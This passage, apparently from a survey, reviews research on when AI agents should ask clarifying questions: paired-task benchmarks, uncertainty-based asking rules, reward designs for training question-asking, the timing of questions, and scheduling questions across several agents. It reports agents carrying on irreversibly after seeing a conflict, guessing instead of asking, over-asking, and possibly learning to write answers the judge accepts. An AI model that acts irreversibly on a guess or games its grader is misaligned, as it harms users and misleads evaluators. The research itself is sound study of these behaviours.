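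### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

A test that contains only incomplete tasks can't distinguish an agent that notices gaps from one that asks out of habit. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, which gives models images they can't interpret without help, such as one in which blocks hide the object. Some models seemed to request help sensibly. But when the researchers replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch, one model (LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna) chose the absurd requests in 49% of cases, compared with 37% for the useful ones.

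*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent earns credit only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts scores zero, as does one that always asks. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

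Liu and colleagues tested 17 models available by May 2026. The average score was 45.7%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4% and GPT-5.5 at 52.5%. Models were correct in about 81% of cases where they should act and 59% of cases where they shouldn't. Skill at the task was almost unrelated to restraint. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have done but held back in only 43.6% of the others. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

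The kind of problem affected scores more than its timing. Agents averaged 61% on pairs with a missing or broken tool and 40% on pairs with missing, ambiguous or conflicting information. A broken tool returns an error, but a request that fits two different actions produces no such signal. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3% on pairs with that kind of request, which are the closest to a hidden goal.

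Some problems came to light only during the work, such as when two records disagreed. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent received the tool result that revealed the problem but carried on. Other agents noticed too late. When told to cancel a flight and book another, with contradictory requirements for the new one, seven models pointed out the contradiction only after cancelling the flight, when asking could no longer restore the traveller's seat.

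### Separating doubt about the request from other doubt

Many agents already report how confident they are, but they can't work out what to do about low confidence from a single number. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because forty shirts match a precise description, or because the person never mentioned a size. It should keep comparing shirts in the first case and ask for the size in the second.

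Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at every step. Action confidence, c, is how sure the agent is that its next action will help, given its understanding of the task. Request uncertainty, u, runs from 0, if the person has fully specified the goal, to 1, if critical details are missing. The agent also explains each number in words, and both remain in its history so that it can take them into account later. The rule for asking uses only the second number:

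ask if u ≥ θ; otherwise take the planned action

Suppose the threshold θ is 0.5. If forty shirts match the request, the agent might report c = 0.4 and u = 0.1, so it carries on. If the size is missing, it might report c = 0.4 and u = 0.8, so it asks. An agent that reported only c would treat the two cases alike. Li and colleagues' method makes a similar distinction by comparing the actions that follow from several readings of a request, but it has to generate those readings first. Matsnev's method needs only one model response per step and works with models that don't expose their internal probabilities.

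Matsnev tested the method with GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on shopping and simulated household tasks, half of which were missing a detail. An F1 score measured how well the agents asked questions in the incomplete tasks and not in the others. On household tasks, the method's average score was, in relative terms, 73% higher than that of a prompt that asked for a single confidence number, and 36% higher than that of one that also kept the number in the agent's history. The method scored highest with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

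The prompts this method outperformed also asked the agent what information might be missing, so the gain probably doesn't come only from a reminder. The fixed rule may contribute as much as the second number. Once u reaches the threshold, the program sends the question regardless of what action the model had planned. This prevents the failure seen in Opus 4.6, which detected a problem but submitted its answer anyway. Like Li and colleagues' method, the rule fails when the model confidently misreads the request. It can also prompt a question whose answer wouldn't change the next action, as can happen with the cooking robot BALI.

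## Whether training makes agents ask better questions

Rules like Matsnev's send a question whatever the model had planned to do. Training tries to change the plan itself, and it has to undo a habit that earlier training probably encouraged. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, blame the practice of rewarding one reply at a time. Suppose a request fits two goals equally well, and a correct result earns 1 point:

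guess now: average reward = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5

ask now: reward = 0, because a question isn't a result

An agent trained on these rewards learns to guess. Scoring the whole conversation encourages it to ask, but it then gets the same 1 point after one good question or ten pointless ones, because the reward doesn't account for the person's time. A lucky guess also scores as much as a well-founded choice, so training on individual successes can reinforce guessing.

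In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) explain that it is hard to teach a model with examples of good questions because the examples would have to reflect what that particular model can and can't do. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model on about 1,300 example conversations, and it never asked anything in their main test. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning methods, which differ mainly in what they score. In all of them, the model tries many conversations, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

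### Rewarding what a question leads to

CollabLLM scores a reply by its likely effect on the rest of the conversation:

1. The model writes a possible reply, such as a question about the tone of an article.
2. A second language model plays a user with a particular goal, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
3. The method scores each continuation for success at the task, subtracts a penalty for length, and adds a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.
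4. The average over the continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.

A question that earns nothing by itself can now score well because of what follows it.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to edit documents, write code and solve maths problems with simulated users, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask for clarification. Their best-known result is an average improvement of 18.5%, but this is relative to low starting scores. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. A 46% gain in "interactivity" is even weaker evidence, because the training rewarded something very similar.

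CIGAsk, the method that Li, Wu and Meng developed, gives each question its own credit. A frozen copy of the model estimates how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

credit = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the answer from 20% to 80%, the credit is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question adds about 0.42 to the reward. A vague question that brings no new information adds roughly nothing. Deng and colleagues' reward for customer-service questions has the same form but uses the probability of the user's goal instead of the probability of the answer.

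The model can't earn this credit until it tries asking, so CIGAsk also rewards or penalises the decision to ask:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test used 1,952 questions about company finances. One asked for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table listed figures for two years. A model that had only been prompted asked for "more context", learned nothing new and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

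The researchers removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Reward during training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus credit for each question | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus reward for the decision to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
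| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The reward for the decision to ask mostly determined how often the model asked, while the credit for each question made the questions more useful. But the model trained only on examples had already scored 0.581, so almost half of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, when the model asked hardly any questions. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little.

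CIGAsk needs someone to label every training request as ambiguous or clear. Benchmarks come with such labels, but ordinary requests don't.

### Rewarding questions about the right details

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use more detailed labels. Their benchmark, AskBench, starts from complete exam-style questions. A language model removes important details and lists them as criteria that the agent should ask about. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A judge model then rewards each turn:

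| Turn | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the list | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list | +1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2 |

With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 400 incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The untrained model reached 49.1% when prompted to ask first. The trained model collected every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of conversations, up from 21.4%, and asked a question after it had them all in only 3.0%, up from 0.3%.

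The gain in accuracy probably overstates the improvement in asking. The trained model's accuracy also rose from 65.3% to 93.6% on complete medical questions, where it had nothing to ask about. It may have become better at medicine, or at writing answers the judge accepts, since the same judge model provided the rewards and scored the tests. The trained model still scored well ahead when a different model judged the answers. The increase in details collected is more direct evidence that its questions improved.

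AskBench weights every detail on its list equally. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing details matter in software engineering. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming tasks. Across 700 incomplete versions, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

They then used Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors that contributed to it, to estimate how much each kind of information helped. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the largest estimated effect (0.183). Among the main categories, details of how to implement the fix came next (0.098), followed by descriptions of the expected behaviour (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that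 people most often omit details that matter less, but the paper gives conflicting figures for whether reports more often lack error information or expected behaviour.

A question about an important detail is still useless if the user can't answer it. To study this, the researchers had two models write questions about the incomplete reports. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to:

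- request something the user could copy, such as an error log;
- ask for a precise value, such as the Python version;
- ask for a small example instead of a description of the whole system;
- concern something the user could do or see.

The question "What is the middleware execution order?" fails because it is about the program's inner workings, which the person reporting a bug may never have seen. For agents that asked more questions, a smaller proportion of the questions were answerable, and the agents' success rate levelled off.

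These findings went into the reward for CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent:

reward = (new + varied + answerable + relevant) / 4

Each term scores the whole set of questions, and the relevance term gives more weight to kinds of information with larger estimated effects. A set that fails any intermediate check scores zero, so the model can't use easy questions to make up for repeating known facts.

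| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

The test had 250 tasks, so CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three tasks. Its reduction in questions is more impressive. CLARITI recovered 75% of the success lost to missing information while asking about two fewer questions per task. But only 37% of its questions were answerable by the study's definition, the same as for GPT-5. CLARITI did better mainly by asking fewer questions and asking a larger share of them about errors (26%, compared with 10% for GPT-5).

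Rewarding answerable questions seems to matter, though it isn't clear why. Without that part of the reward, CLARITI's success rate fell to 24.4%, but the answerable share of its questions fell only from 37% to 34%. A version trained only on examples solved 24.2% of tasks, even though 38% of its questions were answerable. The share of answerable questions therefore can't explain the results by itself.

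### Training for different costs

None of these rewards lets a person say how much they mind being asked. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put that cost in the model's instructions and in the reward:

reward = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. Suppose asking a question would raise the agent's expected accuracy by 10 points without changing the length of its answer. The agent should ask if α, the penalty for a question, is 2 and answer immediately if α is 20. This is the value-of-information rule, but the agent learns from experience when a question is worthwhile instead of calculating it in each conversation. It can also list answers for several readings of the request, which makes sense when the penalty for extra words is small and the penalty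 for questions is large.

The training compares average rewards to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. For each request and pair of costs, the model has many conversations with simulated users who make the same request but mean different things by it. The method finds the sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, with the highest average reward across those meanings. It then trains the model on the best conversations that follow that sequence, and repeats the process three times.

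Before training, Gemma 2 9B didn't respond sensibly to the penalty for asking questions. On AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it even asked more as the penalty rose. After training, it asked less as the penalty rose, including at penalties it hadn't seen before. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 16.2 to 19.9 on AmbigQA and from 55.3 to 65.7 on PACIFIC, the financial dataset that CIGAsk also used.

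This is the most useful of these methods for an agent that serves both a surgeon and someone chatting at home, because one model can suit both. But someone still has to choose α, and Berant and colleagues leave learning α from users for future work. They also allowed at most one question per conversation.

### Whether trained models ask too much

Most of these studies also measured how often the model asked when the request was clear. The table compares each trained model with its untrained version, except for CIGAsk, which is compared with the model trained only on examples. An increase in the left-hand column is useful only if the right-hand column rises by less.

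| Method and test | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, questions about a conversation | 16% → 53% | 10% → 28% |
| CIGAsk, PACIFIC | 0% → 87% | 0% → 26% |
| AskBench training, everyday tasks | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% |
| Berant and colleagues, AmbigQA | 67% → 40% | 65% → 26% |
| Berant and colleagues, PACIFIC | 18% → 43% | 5% → 21% |

In four of the five rows, the gap between the columns widened, so the models became better at telling unclear requests from clear ones. The gap narrowed slightly for AskBench, but that result is uncertain because, judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about eight clear tasks. Still, one would expect that training to cause over-asking, since every request in it lacked something and the model never saw one it should answer immediately.

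Unnecessary questions add up when most requests are clear. About 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test had the same proportion, CIGAsk would ask about 14 necessary questions and 22 unnecessary ones per 100 requests. The same method did much better when Li, Wu and Meng applied it to Gemma 2 9B, which asked questions about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. Its answer score was almost as high, at 0.774. So over-asking seems to depend heavily on the model, not just the reward.

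The figures for Berant and colleagues are averages over runs with different penalties for asking questions, including runs with no penalty, where a model loses nothing by checking a clear request. Even a version that chose the best sequence of actions in hindsight asked questions about 16% of the clear requests in PACIFIC.

CLARITI wasn't tested on whether it refrains from asking questions when a report is complete, because every report it received was incomplete. In one case, it did ask nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

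### Whether the skill carries over to people

Trained models can apply what they learn to some new tasks, as Trinh and colleagues found with databases and programming. Moving from simulated users to people is a bigger change, because in nearly all of this training the simulated user replies at once, knows the answer and reveals only what the agent asks for.

The results depend heavily on the quality of those replies. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced CIGAsk's simulated user with a much smaller model, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller model's reply matched what the user meant in only one. People also misunderstand questions and change their minds, though presumably less often than that.

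Several studies have tested trained assistants with people. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with either the trained assistant CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model prompted to ask questions. People using CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one, and they were more satisfied. The time saving is encouraging, although everyone had to continue for at least eight turns. The satisfaction ratings are harder to interpret because, in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions made people more satisfied but also more likely to accept an answer with a mistake in it.

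Ratings can also reflect an assistant's writing style more than the questions it asks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people compared writing assistants side by side, including two trained with different simulated users. The reasons they gave for their choices included a more natural tone and the absence of unnecessary headings.

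People can be more helpful than simulated users. In *UserRL* (2025), five computer science students played the user in two guessing games. The models tended to do better with the students than with simulated users, partly because the students gave hints even though they were told not to give away the answer. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier finding that the value of careful questioning depends on how much the user volunteers.

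The strongest evidence comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, which trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions about photographs. The method hid between one and 15 details from a long description of a photograph. The model questioned a simulated user, wrote its own description, and was rewarded according to the share of hidden details it recovered. In tests with one question per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When they couldn't ask anything, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing.

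The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, described it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then produced a picture from the assistant's final description. Each person used both the trained and untrained assistants, for 456 rounds in all.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
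| Seconds taken | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better pictures in less time, with fewer questions. But each question was about 21 words longer after adjustment, and people read and wrote more in total, so counting only the questions would overstate how much effort the training saved. The study didn't measure whether the extra reading and writing was more tiring.

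Training also helped less with people than with simulated users. On four measures of how similar the descriptions and pictures were to the originals, it raised scores by 0.014 to 0.034 with people, after adjustment, and by at least 0.040 in every comparison with simulated users. People may have left less for the agent to ask about, since their first descriptions had a median length of 74 words. They could also look at the photograph throughout, which made answering unusually easy.

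This study tests what the assistant asks but not when, because the assistant asked a question every turn and the person decided when to stop. In the simulations, the researchers also let the trained models decide when to stop. The models usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the hidden information than when they had to ask one question for each missing detail.

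## When to ask, and what changes when several agents share one person

Even a well-chosen question can come too late. An agent might spend 30 actions building a report by calendar quarter before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. A question can also come too early, if the agent would soon have found the answer itself. The best moment depends on how quickly an answer loses its value, how soon the person can reply, and what else the agent could do in the meantime.

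### What an answer is worth at different stages

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of when an agent receives a missing detail, separately from its ability to notice the gap. They took 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' set and prevented the agents from asking questions. Instead, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed when it had complete instructions. In other runs, the agent had the detail from the start or never received it.

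The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. As in Pu and colleagues' classification, "goal" means only the thing to deliver, and "input" means the data or files to use.

| Tasks and missing detail | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Online tools, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
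| Office work, goal | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Office work, input | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Coding, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Coding, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Coding, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

The top row shows the clearest effect. Learning the goal 10% of the way through a task raised success by 38 points over never learning it. At 30% the gain was only 10 points, and by 70% there was no gain. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data as CSV for a spreadsheet, but the models chose JSON, a format mainly for programs. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions and start again.

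Gulati and colleagues explain such losses with a simple bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

VoI(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work that the agent has already committed on the basis of the missing detail. If C(t) is 40%, the answer can be worth at most 60% of its original value. The paper defines C(t) as a share of the actions taken so far. Read literally, this would make an answer worthless after a single action that depended on it, so it makes more sense to define C(t) as a share of the whole task. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo its work.

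The paper's main conclusion is that agents must learn the goal almost immediately, while information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through the task. The full results give this contrast little support. On the online-tool tasks, both kinds of information had lost about three-quarters of their benefit by 30% of the way through. On the coding tasks, goal information kept more of its benefit than input information at every stage after the 10% point.

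An answer after the midpoint was worse than none in only a few cells of the table, mostly by small margins, although the abstract presents this as a general result. On the coding tasks, an answer at 90% still raised success by 12 to 25 points. This may be because code is easy to rewrite, but it is also partly an artefact, because some coding tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. In Zou and colleagues' web tasks, a missing requirement that arrived about 60% of the way through also helped a great deal.

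Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 65 combinations of task and model. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence made agents fail every time, and only up to 30%. It makes sense to settle early what the person wants delivered, but a late question still seems better than none when the agent can redo the work.

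Delay also wastes effort in tasks that eventually succeed. On the office tasks, none of the actions before the message were wasted when it came 10% of the way through, but 21.7% were wasted when it came 90% of the way through. On the online-tool tasks, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. An action counted as wasted if it didn't appear in the runs with complete instructions. This measure overstates the waste, because an agent that searches a database for the right table learns something even if a better-informed agent would have skipped the search.

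### When models chose to ask

In another 300 sessions on office tasks, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt told all three that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have asked less without this instruction.

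Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. This is a weak inference, because they derive the best time from results pooled over all the tasks, and the office tasks showed no reliable effect of timing. In the office tasks, answers about inputs gave the best results when they came halfway through, which is when Claude tended to ask. The paper also calls GPT-5.2 an over-asker, although every session was missing some information. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude, in 3% of sessions against 11%, so asking more did not guarantee better results. All three models are much weaker at asking than the leading models of late 2026.

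### Searching, asking or carrying on

In these experiments, the answer always arrived at a fixed moment. A real person may be in a meeting, and the agent may be able to find the answer in old files or do other useful work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Hanzhao Wang, Shengjie Liu and Zhengchao Wang (2026), models this situation mathematically.

Its running example is an agent that handles a purchase for a manager and doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. Records of earlier orders may contain this limit. In each of a series of equal time periods, the agent can either search the records once or do one unit of independent work (work that doesn't need the answer, such as adding shipping to the suppliers' prices). It can send the manager its question at any point without using up a period. The question stays open while the agent searches or works, and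 the agent withdraws it if a search finds the limit. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period.

The model has four costs:

| Symbol | When the agent or person incurs it | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| w | Every period until the task is finished | Delay |
| c | Every search | Computing and use of tools |
| κ | Every question sent | Notifying the person |
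| η | Every question answered | The person's time in replying |

The last two costs divide the interruption cost into a part that the person bears as soon as the notification arrives and a part that a withdrawn question avoids. The agent tries to minimise the expected total:

w · periods + c · searches + κ · questions sent + η · answers

Searching becomes less promising with each failure, since a failure suggests that the records don't contain the answer. Let p be the initial probability that they do, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next one succeeds:

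q(k) = p · α · (1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p · (1 − α)^k]

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. The chance for the next search falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, 8% after three, 4% after four and 2% after five.

### When a blocked agent should stop searching

An agent that has finished its independent work can only search or wait for the person. Wang, Liu and Wang proved that its best policy has two thresholds, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching after asking.

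Once the agent has sent its question and the person is away, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

The bracket is what a successful search would save, which is the person's effort in answering and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, the search cost is 0.1, and the person is available half the time, the bracket is 3, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. With the chances of success above, the agent keeps searching until it has failed five times.

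The decision to ask also depends on the cost of notifying the person, which the agent can still avoid at that stage:

| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

When the penalty for notifying the person is low, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits. When the penalty is 60, it searches before asking, even if the chance of success is too low to justify searching after asking, because finding the answer would avoid the notification.

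### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent with plenty to do is often right to put off its question if the person replies at once. The fetcher, for example, loses nothing by walking to the toolbox before it asks which tool to pick up. But when a reply may take time, an agent that asks early can work while it waits. If it searches instead, it uses up time it could have spent working.

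Suppose that one search is enough to show whether the records contain the answer, and that they do with probability 0.5. The costs of delay, notifying and answering are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The expected total costs are then:

| Independent work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

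An agent with no other work should search first. It needs the person only if the search fails, so the person has to answer with probability 0.5. An agent with one unit of other work should ask immediately. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent works. If not, the agent searches, and the person has to answer later only if that search fails. The person now has to answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

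The advantage of asking is small here, and it disappears if the penalty for notifying the person rises from 1 to more than 1.1. The direction of the effect is more robust. When the agent could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang, Liu and Wang calculated.

The policy works only because the agent can withdraw its question. If asking ended the search, the agent with one unit of work should search first, for a total cost of 3.60. When it can withdraw the question, it should ask at once, which lowers the total cost to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person answers from 0.5 to 0.75. Finishing sooner saves 0.75 and searching less saves 0.05, while the extra notifications add 0.50 and the extra answers add 0.25.

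So an agent that asks more can still make better use of the person's time, if the four costs reflect what the person cares about. A manager who found a notification slightly more disruptive than one period of delay would be right to prefer the agent that searches first. With repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, but increased the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of settings.

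Some software already lets agents work while they wait for a person to reply. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which an agent can, for instance, retrieve a customer's history while its request for confirmation is pending. Any action that needs the person's consent still has to wait.

### When several agents need the same person

Many people now supervise more than one agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run at least three agents at once at some point each week.

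An agent's question can easily go unnoticed when one person is running several agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding agents, usually three at a time. Errors and requests for clarification needed their attention most urgently, but were also what they missed most often. Some came back to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer.

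The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised tasks completed per minute by 63%. The tool did several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from developers noticing questions sooner. The developers also didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. People who can see which agents are waiting still have to decide which question to answer first.

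Wang, Liu and Wang use three tasks to prove that no scoring rule based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone is always best, if the person answers the question with the highest score. In these tasks, the agents have no other work, the person is always available, and one search is enough to establish whether the records hold the answer. Each search carries a penalty of 0.01, while notifying the person and getting an answer each carry a penalty of 0.05.

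| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose only A and B are waiting. While the person answers one agent's question, the other agent searches. This first period costs 5.11 whichever agent the person answers first: 5 for delay, 0.1 for the question and its answer, and 0.01 for the search.

- If the person answers A, B's search fails 90% of the time, and B then costs another 1.1. The total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10.
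- If the person answers B, A's search fails 25% of the time, and A then costs another 4.1. The total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135.

The person should therefore answer A first. Now add C, whose delay raises the cost of the first period to 5.61.

- If the person answers A, there is a 10% chance that only C remains, at a cost of 0.6, and a 90% chance that B and C both remain, at a cost of 2.2. The total is 5.61 + 0.06 + 1.98 = 7.65.
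- If the person answers B, there is a 75% chance that only C remains, and a 25% chance that A and C both remain, at a cost of 5.2. The total is 5.61 + 0.45 + 1.30 = 7.36.

Now the person should answer B first. Answering C first would give a loss of 7.86. A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C in the next period. If the person helps A instead, B will almost certainly still need an answer, and C will wait behind it.

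A and B are the same in both cases, so a score calculated from each task alone cannot rank A above B in one and B above A in the other. But such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of sets and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. A good score for each question would therefore usually be enough with a few agents.

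### Pricing the delay that each question causes

Finding the best plan for every combination of tasks becomes impractical as their number grows. Wang, Liu and Wang instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, then combine the results:

estimated cost = Σ V_i + Σ Δ_ij

Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

V_i is the lowest expected loss on task i if it has the person to itself, and V_ij is the lowest expected total loss on tasks i and j if they share the person. Sharing therefore adds an expected loss of Δ_ij = V_ij − (V_i + V_j). For example, suppose that two blocked agents can get their answers only from a person who is available half the time, and that each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The person should help with the more urgent task first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so Δ_ij is 2.

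In each period, the pairwise policy compares the possible plans. A plan specifies which question to send, which one the person, if available, should answer, and whether each agent searches, works or waits. The policy adds the cost of the period to the estimated cost of what would remain, carries out the plan with the lowest total, and repeats the calculation once the results are in. In the example with A, B and C, it correctly has the person answer B first, because only two tasks can remain after any answer and the estimate is exact for two tasks.

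The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack answers. When no search can succeed, so that every answer must come from the person, the policy's cost is at most twice the lowest possible. There is no such general guarantee while searches might still succeed, which is the model's main case.

Looking only at pairs of questions can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose 12 agents each have nine periods of independent work and the person can answer one question per period. The person could answer any two questions in time, so every pairwise price starts at zero, but 12 questions won't fit into nine periods. A version of the policy that postponed questions whenever two plans looked equally good cost 163 here, against an optimum of 114. The recommended version avoids this by answering a question whenever there is a tie.

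### How much coordination saves

Wang, Liu and Wang compared the policy with simpler rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Saved by using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | |
| Price each task as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
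| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

Most of the 18% to 31% savings over the common rules comes from pricing each task separately, because this weighs a search against a question sensibly. Coordinating the agents with pairwise prices adds only 1.1% on average for these small sets. The pairwise prices help more when more tasks compete for the person, and saved 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

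The extra saving comes mainly from agents searching more. An agent that considers only its own task searches only when it expects a net saving on that task. But a successful search also frees the person to help another agent, and the pairwise prices include this benefit.

A case study then used a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as the agent. In each of four tasks, it had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated limit on delivery time. Its independent work was to find the current quotes and calculate the full prices. A search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as drafts, outdated versions and limits for other purchases. A script stood in for the person and always gave the right limit. The table shows the average cost over ten sets of tasks in each setting.

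| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each task priced alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other rules when the person was always available and search costs were high. Coordination helped most when the person was rarely available and search costs were high, reducing average cost by 11.2% compared with evaluating each task alone. This saving varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2%. The model predicts a saving of 9.4%, which makes the result more credible than ten sets alone would.

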